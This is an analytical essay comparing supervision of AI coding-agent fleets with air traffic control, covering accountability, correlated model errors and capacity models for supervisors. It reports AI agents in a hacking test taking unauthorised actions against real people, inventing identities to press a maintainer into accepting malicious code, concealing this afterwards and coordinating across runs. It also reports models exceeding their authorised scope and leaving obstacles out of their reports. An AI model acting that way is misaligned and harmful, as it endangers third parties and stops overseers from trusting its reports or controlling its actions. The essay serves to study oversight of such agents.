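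Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, disagrees with critics who say developers are becoming managers. In *The Conductor Developer*, Laycock (2026) says she thinks they are using the same engineering expertise in a different place and more often. She compares the developer to the conductor of an orchestra, who could play the instruments but is there to keep the whole piece in mind. This describes someone checking that the parts belong together well, but an orchestra plays from a finished score, and supervisors are often still deciding what they want while the agents work. Laycock has heard from developers who run eight, ten or twelve agents before they become the bottleneck, two or three times as many as Osmani. Neither of them reports how many errors got through.

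### Where the two camps part

Both camps agree that a supervisor's attention is limited and that somebody should be able to see what the agents are doing. They disagree about the four features of air traffic that the analogy depends on.

One difference is who answers for each agent. An aircraft has a pilot, but critics say an agent has nobody on board to answer for the result, as with a driverless car that a remote assistant only advises. Osmani therefore makes the person who accepts the work responsible, while Cox makes it the person who authorised the action.

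It also matters how alike the tasks are. Airia hopes that rules about precedence will settle most conflicts between agents, much as a controller's few remedies settle conflicts between flights. Osmani argues that each agent brings a separate problem that the supervisor has to understand from scratch, so the number of agents is a poor measure of the supervisor's workload.

The camps also disagree about whether safety can be measured. Airia focuses on clashes that software can detect. Osmani worries about an agent that causes no clashes but builds the wrong thing, which a supervisor can discover only by judging the work.

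Cox and the sellers of traffic control for agents also disagree about whether agents work in a bounded space, like a sector of airspace. The sellers offer a platform that tracks every agent in a company. Cox objects that an agent with a master key can go wherever the key works, including systems nobody thought to watch.

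## Who answers for an agent as a pilot answers for an aircraft

Critics of the comparison object that an agent has no pilot. The seriousness of this objection depends on what a pilot does for the controller, who never touches the aircraft's controls. US flight rules set out much of the pilot's role, so each part can be compared with what an AI agent, or someone behind it, does.

### What a pilot does for a controller

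A controller needs only a few seconds to tell an aircraft to descend to 33,000 feet because the crew do everything else. They reduce power, level off, watch the fuel and the weather, and deal with whatever breaks, while the controller turns to the next aircraft.

This works only if crews do what they agreed to do. Under the US rule in eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, a pilot may deviate from a clearance only if the controller amends it, there is an emergency, or the collision avoidance system orders a manoeuvre. In the last two cases, the pilot must tell the controller as soon as possible. A pilot who is unsure what a clearance means must ask immediately, and may not, without permission, follow a clearance given to another pilot.

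Controllers can therefore assume that each aircraft is following their last instruction unless its pilot has said otherwise. The readback checks that the pilot heard the instruction correctly, and these duties cover what happens afterwards. Controllers still watch the display, but they can give most of their attention to aircraft whose paths will cross.

The pilot in command's final authority limits this obedience and comes with a duty to explain. Under eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a pilot who breaks a flight rule in an emergency must send the FAA a written report if the agency asks for one.

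Pilots also have to notice when a controller's instruction would make them break a rule. Midwest Flyer's *Don't accept a clearance* discusses a question to the FAA about a Caravan, a small single-engine aircraft, that a controller had assigned 4,000 feet. The answer depended on whether the descent was necessary for landing, and the FAA concluded that it was not, because the controller wanted the aircraft there to keep it apart from other traffic. An altitude that keeps aircraft apart can still be wrong for one of them, and that aircraft's pilot is best placed to know.

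Controllers can rely in this way on pilots they don't know because a regulator has examined them. To command an American airliner, a pilot needs an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 hours of flying, and a separate qualification for that type of jet. The pilot must also pass regular checks afterwards.

The rules even let a controller hand over the job's central duty of keeping aircraft apart. Under visual separation, which is used at lower altitudes, a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft can accept responsibility for staying clear of it. The two aircraft may then pass closer than the usual minimum, and the controller has one less pair to keep apart.

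A pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or may lose sight of the right one. In January 2025, the crew of a US Army helicopter near Washington told the controller that they could see an airliner and asked for visual separation. The helicopter then hit the airliner, killing 67 people. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers*, controllers in the tower saw warnings at least 20 seconds before the collision and tried to notify both aircraft.

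When a supervisor tells one agent to stay out of the files another is editing, the supervisor is asking for something like visual separation. The instruction fails in a similar way if the agent is working from an old copy and cannot see the other agent's changes.

### Two authorities over one aircraft

A pilot with final authority may receive contradictory orders and have to choose between them. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft. When two equipped aircraft are on a collision course, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend. The controller on the ground takes no part in this.

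On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, was converging with a cargo jet flown by two pilots at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller responsible for them, in Zurich, was working alone at two displays, and maintenance had reduced his warning equipment. He noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the airliner to descend.

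Seconds later, TCAS instructed the airliner's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The airliner's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction to descend, and the cargo crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed either crew to do.

German investigators concluded that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. They also faulted the Swiss air traffic company for tolerating a single controller on duty at night. International rules now make clear that a pilot must follow a TCAS order even if the controller has said the opposite. US rules also allow pilots to do this, but require them to tell the controller.

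Supervisors will face this problem wherever software can block or redirect an agent. Suppose a supervisor tells an agent to finish moving a customer database, and a monitoring program orders it to stop because the transfer looks like theft. If nobody has decided which order takes priority, the agent has to choose, and two agents with different instructions may choose differently. The supervisor also needs to know immediately that the program has intervened, because otherwise the next instruction may make things worse, as the controller's repeated order did.

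The order of priority was relatively easy to settle in aviation because TCAS does one thing, for less than a minute, in a situation where its information is nearly always better than the controller's. A program that monitors agents has to judge many kinds of action, and the supervisor will sometimes be right to overrule it.

Saying that an agent has no pilot can mean that nobody bears the consequences of its actions, that nobody has tested it as thoroughly as pilots are tested, that it doesn't reliably follow its instructions, or that copies of it fail together. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

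### Accountability

A captain who makes a bad decision may lose a licence, a job or their life, but an agent has none of these to lose. This can make it harder to find out what went wrong. An O'Reilly article on managing agents points out that the threat of dismissal or prosecution pushes people towards the truth. Without that pressure, an agent may give a confident and coherent account of its actions that is false. The writer therefore wants every input, output and tool call recorded in a form the agent cannot alter. His company, Redpanda, is building software to do this.

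He also asks where the blame for an agent's mistake should fall, since its deployer, the author of its instructions and the user it was serving could each be held to account. Each flight, by contrast, has one pilot in command. An agent is also easy to copy, and a hundred copies may share one identity, much like the shared accounts Cox criticises. The writer would give every running copy its own identity, linked to one task and one person.

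The usual reply is that a company that deploys agents can answer for them as an airline answers for its flights. Aviation already divides responsibility between the airline and the captain. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an airline is responsible for operational control, which means authority over starting, conducting and ending its flights. The captain commands the aircraft and crew and is responsible for the safety of everyone on board. Passengers can sue the airline without identifying which employee made the mistake.

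Recent law supports part of this reply. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that the harm was unforeseeable. In the European Union, member states must adopt revised product liability rules by December 2026. These rules count software as a product, so some people injured by a defective system will be able to claim compensation from its maker.

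Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also thinks people have to answer for what agents do, because agents are "created by humans and they're tasked by humans", he told Scientific American.

Liability settles who pays after an accident and gives companies a reason to be careful. But an airline also provides a captain who is responsible for each flight. If the deploying company stands in for the airline, its agents still have no captains, and in practice the supervisor takes on that role. A controller handling ten flights has a captain responsible for each one, while a supervisor with ten agents answers to the company for all ten. Each extra agent therefore adds to the supervisor's responsibility as well as their monitoring work.

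### Training

A controller knows from a pilot's license that the pilot has met a fixed standard on a fixed list of tasks. Developers test their models too, sometimes on more tasks than a pilot's examination covers, but models improve much faster than people do. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra solved 50.3% of the tasks in a test of command-line work, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, solved 21.5%. A supervisor who learned to work with agents built on last year's models may be underestimating this year's.

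The results are harder to use than a licence, though, because a model's error rate can depend heavily on its effort setting, and a licensed captain has no such setting. OpenAI also measured how often Terra made mistakes on prompts chosen to induce errors. The rate was 16.7% at low effort and 4.3% at maximum effort. Higher effort generally costs more to run.

A supervisor also can't infer much about an agent's next attempt from one passed test. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined agents that tried the same task repeatedly under identical conditions, and found 515 combinations of model and task in which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Since the model's ability and the task's difficulty stayed the same, the difference came from chance. A language model picks among likely next steps partly at random, and one unusual choice early on can lead to a long series of others.

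The same research suggests a possible substitute for a pilot's standard procedures. In 58% of the tasks, successful runs by different models tended to use much the same tools, and the researchers argue that straying from this common path is itself a cause of failure. If so, a program could warn a supervisor when an agent leaves the path, much as a controller sees an aircraft drifting off its route. The other 42% of tasks have no such clear path, so a supervisor would have to judge whether an unusual approach is a mistake or a good idea.

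Pilots keep their training from one flight to the next, while a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The equivalent in aviation would be an airline replacing all its captains at once without telling the controllers, and a regulator would want to examine the new captains first. A writer for O'Reilly wants the record of each agent's decision to include which versions of the model, instructions and tools were in use.

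### Cooperation

Pilots refuse bad instructions and follow good ones, but agents can fail at either. A writer for O'Reilly calls agents "directable to a fault", meaning that they carry out a bad plan without objecting as a colleague might. Other agents keep going when they should have stopped, which worries safety researchers more.

In August, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* (2026). It describes 122 runs of hacking exercises in which agents built on seven models had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models stayed within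 their limits in all 44 of their runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

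Flight rules require a pilot who departs from a clearance to report it as soon as possible, whereas this agent concealed what it had done. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts. Each run was supposed to be separate, so a supervisor watching one agent would not have known that it was building on another's work.

AISI had created unusually permissive conditions. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block help with hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task could not be solved within its intended scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models with safety training did not need telling. But agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had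 everything required to solve it properly. AISI does not know to what extent the agents believed the people they contacted were fictional.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects to the idea that the agents rebelled: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, finds it more worrying that agents from several developers took routes nobody had authorised, since those developers have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a separate test.

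The evidence is compatible with both readings. A supervisor who sets a difficult goal and leaves every route open has given the agent something less precise than a clearance, which fits Mitchell's point. But pilots know without being told that they should not deceive people during a flight, and Hobbhahn is right that supervisors cannot yet assume the same of agents.

OpenAI had trouble with the same two duties, staying within the clearance and reporting a departure from it, in a model it planned to launch in October. It shelved the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in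 terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at staying within its authorised scope than the previous version, which OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had described as better than GPT-5.6 Sol in this respect. This may be partly because users want agents that do not give up. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing tasks completely, and Jain said it was hard to keep a model within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. A pilot has clearer guidance, because the rules list the reasons that justify a deviation, and completing the task is not one of them.

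OpenAI has released other models since then, and its own test results for them are mixed. Help Net Security reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about what it could not do. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two newer models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. These omissions are especially awkward for a supervisor, who can manage a fleet only by reading a short report and moving on, because they make the report look like good news.

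Pilots deviate from instructions too. They mishear altitudes, miss turns and sometimes break rules on purpose, and they have a duty to report deviations because controllers expect some. AISI's result does not show that agents are worse on average. One run in twelve went wrong, but that was in a hacking test with the filters off. A fair comparison would need deviations per clearance on ordinary flights and per instruction in ordinary work with agents, and it would have to separate mistakes from deliberate deviations.

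The more useful difference is what happens after a deviation. An aircraft that levels off at the wrong altitude shows up on the controller's display within seconds, and its pilot has every reason to help correct it. AISI's agents were active from 25 to 28 July before a general security monitor flagged unusual data traffic. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time and is now introducing some.

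Controllers also have to deal with aircraft that do not answer. When only the radio has failed, the pilot follows a published procedure in place of the controller's instructions. In clear weather, the pilot continues visually and lands as soon as practicable. In cloud, the pilot follows the last route the controller assigned and chooses the altitude by fixed rules. Controllers know these rules, so they can predict where the aircraft will go and move other traffic out of the way. If the crew are unconscious, nobody on the ground can fly the aircraft. Fighter pilots may fly alongside to look through the cockpit windows, but they cannot take over either.

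A supervisor can switch an agent off, which a controller can't do to an aircraft. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But stopping an agent doesn't recall messages it has already sent, and O'Reilly's writer points out that revoking a shared password may also stop a dozen other agents that were working properly. Agents could also have something like the radio failure procedure, such as an instruction to finish the current step, save their work and wait if the supervisor doesn't reply. This would help only with agents that follow the instruction when nobody is watching.

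### Independent failure

A controller's capacity depends on crews failing separately. Even unreliable pilots would be manageable if they went wrong at different times. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten aircraft in a sector has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious crew error in any given hour. If the crews err independently, the chance that two or more do so in the same hour is about one in 22,000. If all ten share a fault and always err together, the average number of errors is the same, but one hour in every 1,000 brings ten emergencies at once.

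Agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, and different models share many too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong answers would produce 33%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using more accurate models may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

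Agreement on wrong answers doesn't show how often two models are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that covers both. Of the cases where at least one of two models is wrong, it is the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. Suppose two agents each get 10 of 100 tasks wrong, five of those tasks are the same, and they give the same wrong answer on four. They agree on 80% of their joint failures, but on only four of the 15 tasks where at least one failed, or 27%. For a supervisor, the 27% figure is closer to the chance that a second agent would repeat the first one's mistake.

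People also share errors, though apparently less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly in step. The paper cites earlier research in which the figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Pilots may err more alike than forecasters because they learn the same procedures. The models were old by 2026 standards, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more varied.

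Results from programming are closer to what fleets do. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. Versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. The experiment repeated one from 1986, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that human programmers working separately also made many of the same mistakes. Much of the agents' trouble came from the task description, because different agents went wrong at the same few weak points in it.

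Given that finding, a supervisor who sees three agents make the same mistake has good reason to check their instructions first, and one correction may fix all three. A controller who hears three pilots misread a procedure would likewise suspect the procedure.

Having several agents do the same work and accepting the most common answer helps somewhat. The 48 programs failed less often on average when the researchers combined them by majority vote. But in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers 224 programming problems and twelve models, groups of three or five programs achieved only about 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have brought, and less than 30% when one model had written all of them.

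A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

Choosing among models' answers also cannot help when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2%, so any method that picks one model's answer cannot score above 94.8%. Based on how often pairs of models erred together, Chen would have predicted a shared failure rate of only about 2%. Checking models only in pairs will therefore underestimate how often all of them fail. With only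 17 such problems, the exact rate is uncertain.

Using models from different companies does little by itself to reduce correlated errors. On a mix of easier questions, Chen found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors of models from the same family and 0.46 between those from different families. On harder questions, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. These figures support Osmani's warning about relying on several AI reviewers.

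These studies mostly gave every model the same question. Agents in a fleet usually have different tasks, so they have fewer chances to make the same mistake. They can still share a habit, such as assuming that code is finished when its tests pass, or be vulnerable to the same malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Sharing a model raised the odds of the same trouble, but copies of one model don't always behave alike, as the mixed results in *Capable but Unreliable* show. In AISI's test, nearly all the unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5, yet 34 of its 43 runs stayed within bounds.

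Aviation has shared faults too, mostly in the aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the same flight control software pushed their noses down. Regulators around the world then grounded every aircraft of the type, and airlines flew others in their place. A supervisor whose agents all run on one model likewise has to be ready to stop the whole fleet at once. Another model could take over the work, but the supervisor would have to check it for the same fault.

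## How many agents one person can handle when their tasks differ

Even if agents were as dependable as airline pilots, one supervisor could handle only a limited number of them. Planners can estimate a controller's limit in advance because most aircraft in a sector need about the same amount of attention. Nobody has an equivalent estimate for supervisors, whose agents may be doing unrelated work. Capacity is calculated in nearly the same way for both jobs, though, and much of a controller's capacity depends on the aircraft being alike.

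### Thirty-six seconds per aircraft

From 1995 to 2018, the FAA estimated a sector's capacity by assuming that each aircraft takes up 36 seconds of a controller's time. Planners divided the average time aircraft spent in the sector by 36 seconds. For a ten-minute crossing, the result is 16.7, and the table in the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) lists a value of 17. A sector with five-minute crossings gets 8. The values stop rising at 18, for crossings of 11 minutes or more.

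A controller handling 17 aircraft would have no time to spare, so 17 is a warning level. When forecast traffic reaches it, software alerts the staff who manage traffic flow, usually at least an hour ahead. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seventy per cent of 16.7 is about 12 aircraft. The FAA's rule did not include a 70% limit, so 12 only illustrates what a comfortable load might be.

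Sources differ on what the 36 seconds covers. *Traffic Management Model for Determining Sector Capacity* (2014), a presentation from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, describes it as the average time a controller spends interacting with a flight. *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction* (Welch, Cho and colleagues, 2013) treats it as the time needed to hand an aircraft over between sectors, excluding conflict resolution and routine monitoring.

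Welch and colleagues built a fuller model with four kinds of work. Some work is constant, handovers and recurring tasks such as monitoring grow in proportion to the number of aircraft, and conflicts grow with the square of that number, because each new aircraft could conflict with every aircraft already there. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. They fitted the model to the ten busiest days of 2007 at each US en route centre. The best fit had 14 seconds per aircraft for handovers and nine seconds per aircraft in every ten minutes for recurring tasks, which gave an average capacity of 17.8 aircraft. Other divisions of the work fitted almost as well, so the estimate of total workload is more reliable than the estimates for each kind of work.

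The old rule measured how long aircraft spent in each sector but assumed that they needed the same attention everywhere. Hanson, Gulding and Afshar write in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Parameter* that it could therefore set the limit too high in a sector where two streams of traffic merge, and too low in one where every aircraft flies the same way at a constant altitude. The FAA gave similar reasons in *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) for replacing the rule with a model of controllers' workload, which it developed with MITRE, a research organisation. A single figure for attention proved too crude even for aircraft, which are much more alike than agents' tasks.

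The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, a review of research on controllers and drone operators, describes a simulation experiment that gives some idea of how much variety matters. Eight controllers first handled 6, 12 and 18 aircraft. The researchers then kept the number at 12 and varied the mix of arrivals and departures, the mix of aircraft types, and how often pilots missed or failed to carry out an instruction. Performance tended to worsen as the traffic became more complex, but the review reports no such trend as the number of aircraft rose. Eight people are too few to settle how much variety matters, and the complex sessions changed several things at once.

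Similar tasks help air traffic controllers because they already know the sector, the rules and the remedies before an aircraft arrives. They have to learn only a few new facts about each aircraft, such as its route and altitude, and the display and the question stay the same from one aircraft to the next, so the time per aircraft is short and fairly predictable. A supervisor of AI agents who turns from a payment bug to a page layout has to recall a different program, goal and set of things that could go wrong.

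Controllers' managers can also forecast the load from the flight plans that airlines file, but a supervisor of AI agents has no comparable schedule of when agents will get stuck.

### Fan-out

Roboticists estimate how many machines one person can operate, a number they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level and how long the operator must then attend to it. Fan-out is the first time divided by the second, plus one for the robot that has the operator's attention.

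The FAA's old rule gives the same answer. An aircraft that spends 600 seconds in a sector and needs 36 seconds of attention is unattended for 564 seconds, so the limit is 564/36 + 1, or about 16.7 aircraft.

Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes, then needs five minutes of the supervisor's time. The fan-out is 20/5 + 1, or five agents, which keeps the supervisor busy for the whole 25-minute cycle. If the supervisor should be busy only 70% of the time, the number falls to 3.5 agents.

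The number of agents one person can handle depends heavily on the task. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot that travels in a given direction until it meets a rock or a tree, then waits for instructions. If the same area has more obstacles, the robots stop more often, so one person can run fewer of them, even though the robots are the same. Unclear instructions and unfamiliar code are similar obstacles for a coding agent.

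A robot can run unattended for longer without getting any more done, since slowing it down would make it stop less often. Unattended time also depends partly on who is supervising the agent. When a robot is moving quickly towards its target but into a dead end, its operator often notices and steps in before it gets stuck, and operators who distrust their robots step in even sooner.

More robots also don't help if there is nothing for them to do, as with a third robot when there are only two targets to reach. Amelia, the invented developer, declined a fourth agent for this reason.

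Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the formula. A drone may wait while its operator works out what to do, while the operator deals with another drone, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They count the first kind of wait as part of the attention time, so the formula becomes one plus the unattended time divided by the sum of the attention time and the other two waits.

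If the supervisor of the same coding agents needs three extra minutes each time to recall what an agent was doing, the denominator rises from five minutes to eight, and the fan-out falls to 20/8 + 1, or 3.5. In practice, the supervisor can handle three agents, with a little time left over. Recovering context is more a matter of attention than of waiting, but it reduces the fan-out in the same way.

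To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had people supervise four identical simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, and the operators revised the plans when something unexpected happened and sometimes armed or fired weapons. Including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%. The largest delays occurred when operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. Even with a highly automated system that needed people only for exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

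Cummings and Mitchell present the revised formula as an upper limit on how many drones a person could manage, but even that limit may be too high. The 2025 dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* criticises older fan-out models for overly optimistic predictions, partly because they mix up what a robot can do with how its operator behaves.

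The formula also assumes identical machines doing independent tasks. Crandall and Cummings (2007) make the same assumption and warn that mixed teams of robots raise additional issues.

When agents have different tasks, a supervisor can add up the share of time each one takes. In an invented example, an agent on a routine migration might work alone for 38 minutes and then need two minutes of attention, which takes up 5% of the supervisor's time. Ten such agents would use half of it. An agent on a hard bug might work alone for 15 minutes and then need ten minutes of attention, which takes up 40%. Two of these agents would use 80% of the supervisor's time, more than the ten migration agents.

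### Why uneven requests mean longer waits

Adding up each agent's share of the supervisor's time doesn't account for waiting. Two agents may need the supervisor at the same moment, and one then has to wait. How long it waits depends on how busy the supervisor is and how much the requests vary in length. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula from queueing theory gives the average wait for a simple version of this problem.

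Call the fraction of time the supervisor is busy *ρ*, the average length of a request *S*, and the average wait *W*. When a new request arrives, the chance that the supervisor is busy is *ρ*. If so, the request has to wait for the rest of the current one, which takes an average time *R*. It also waits for any requests already in line, which add *ρW* on average. So *W* = *ρR* + *ρW*, which rearranges to:

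*W* = *R* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

Variation in how long requests take affects *R*, which equals *S*(1 + *C*²)/2, where *C* is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the request times divided by their average). If every request takes exactly five minutes, *C* is zero, and when a new request arrives, the current one has an average of two and a half minutes left.

Suppose that requests average 5 minutes and the supervisor is busy 70% of the time. If *C* is 0.3, a typical request takes between 3.5 and 6.5 minutes, and the average wait is about 6 minutes. If *C* is 2, the average wait is about 29 minutes, although the supervisor does the same amount of work.

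*C* would be 2 if nine requests in ten took 1 minute 40 seconds and the tenth took 35 minutes. The average would still be five minutes, but the long requests would take up 70% of the supervisor's working time. If the supervisor was busy when a new request arrived, they would probably be handling a long one, and quick questions would pile up behind it.

The average waits, in minutes, for five-minute requests are:

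| Supervisor's load | Similar requests (*C* = 0.3) | Moderately varied (*C* = 1) | Very uneven (*C* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| 70% | 6 | 12 | 29 |
| 90% | 25 | 45 | 113 |

When requests are very uneven, the supervisor could be busy only about 34% of the time to keep the wait at about 6 minutes. They could therefore handle roughly half as many agents as with similar requests, if each agent asks for help equally often.

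The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate, and that one person handles them one at a time without favouring short ones. Supervisors can reduce the average wait by always picking a short request over a long one when choosing what to do next. In the example with a 35-minute request, this cuts the average wait from 29 minutes to about 14. It works only if they can tell which requests are short before opening them, and a question that looks trivial may reveal a serious mistake.

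Agents wait longer for a person's attention when their requests arrive in a bunch. This can happen when agents started together on similar tasks finish together, or when agents that run on the same model get stuck on the same vague instruction at about the same time.

Fleets of three or four agents break a more basic assumption, because an agent waiting for an answer cannot ask another question, which limits the queue. Suppose four agents keep a supervisor busy 70% of the time with five-minute requests. The supervisor starts a request every 7.1 minutes on average, so each agent gets a turn every 28.6 minutes. Subtracting the five minutes spent on the request leaves at most 23.6 minutes for waiting, even if the agent does no useful work between requests, so the average wait cannot be 29 minutes.

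Agents in small fleets still have to wait for attention. The fan-out formula gave five agents when each worked for 20 minutes and then needed five minutes of attention, but only if requests never overlapped. A standard model of a few machines sharing one repairer allows for random timing. With moderately varied working times and requests (a *C* of 1), each agent waits about 6 minutes for attention. The agents then work 64% of the time, compared with 80% if they took perfect turns. The Pollaczek–Khinchine figures suit a small team answering questions from a hundred agents better than they suit one developer with three terminals.

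The harm from waiting also depends on what an agent does in the meantime. A coding agent that stops to ask a question loses only its own time, while one that continues on a wrong assumption produces more work to undo.

Supervisors can also shorten the queue by giving each request less thought, as controllers do when traffic surges. This may keep every agent busy but let more errors through.

### Experiments with drones

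The closest experimental evidence comes from drones, because one person supervises several machines with no pilot on board. Cummings and Mitchell's survey of earlier simulations found that operators could control one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how much the machines did on their own. That range is too wide to give much guidance without a description of the task.

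The Defense Intelligence Agency's review of whether one astronaut could control a fleet of unmanned spacecraft gives three limits: 16 craft when the operator only chooses destinations, seven for moderately complex piloting or missions, and four for complex, dissimilar craft. The review found no published research on that question, so it drew on other work. The limits come from three separate studies, not from one experiment that made the tasks steadily harder.

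The figure of 16 comes from a study by Cummings in which people redirected cruise missiles in flight. The missiles needed little piloting and seldom interacted with one another. The review compares the operator to a chess grandmaster walking from board to board in many games at once. It describes the result as consistent with earlier research on air traffic in which pilots resolved their own conflicts.

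The figure of seven comes from later work by Cummings that took waiting times into account. The review says this work mixed different types of aircraft, but it appears to mean the 2008 paper by Cummings and Mitchell, which describes its drones as homogeneous. Everyone in that experiment supervised four drones, so if that is the source, seven is a prediction from a model.

The figure of four comes from Ruff's study of three levels of automation, which the review describes but does not list in its references. According to the review, Ruff concluded that four was the absolute maximum. Cummings objected that Ruff's operators had a much more demanding piloting task. The review's account of the study does not mention dissimilar craft.

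Judging by the three numbers, people seem able to manage fewer machines when each needs more from them. But the machines, displays and tasks all differed between studies, so the effect of variety can't be separated out. The numbers are no basis for telling a supervisor that four is the limit for agents with mixed tasks.

ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) is a more careful review, by a group of universities working for the FAA. At the time, US rules prohibited one person from operating several small drones at once, and the FAA wanted to know what it would need to learn before relaxing them. The review covers about 100 papers, mostly on groups of two to 20 vehicles. None reported a field study of missions like those companies want to fly. Most simulations did not reproduce realistic flight, few studies measured safety outcomes such as collisions or lost aircraft, and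 many relied on asking participants how hard the work felt.

ASSURE then designed two scenarios that differ in how similar and independent the drones are, which also matters for AI agents. In one, a person in a climate-controlled room supervises up to 100 identical delivery drones, each making its own delivery. In the other, a person in difficult terrain supervises up to 11 drones of different types that must cooperate to light a controlled fire along a ridge. The researchers chose these numbers when they designed the scenarios, so they are not measured limits, but they do show how many more drones experienced researchers thought worth testing when the drones were alike and independent.

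Human factors researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center also found the question harder than they expected. According to Aerospace America, they flew five drones at once, each with its own supervisor, then ran simulations in which one person monitored several. Operators who saw static mock-ups of a ten-vehicle display worried about the amount of information. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and would probably need a new display.

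A consultant who attended their presentation took this to mean that more than four aircraft would be problematic. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, was more cautious, saying that the results might not apply to every kind of drone operation and that how many aircraft one person can monitor depends on what the operator has to do. The static mock-ups also didn't test how well anyone performed with ten vehicles.

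### What developers manage in practice

Most evidence about software developers comes from those who already run several agents by choice. Long and colleagues interviewed developers who mostly worked with two to four sessions at once. Their individual maximums in an ordinary setup ranged from three to eight, though one also sent small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. These developers were doing nearly half their coding with parallel sessions, so they had probably found numbers that suited them.

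The developer with 20 sessions fits the idea that small, separate tasks raise the limit. Another developer, running five or six sessions at a time, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". In terms of the fan-out formula, that developer was close to fully loaded, with no time to recover from a question that took longer than usual.

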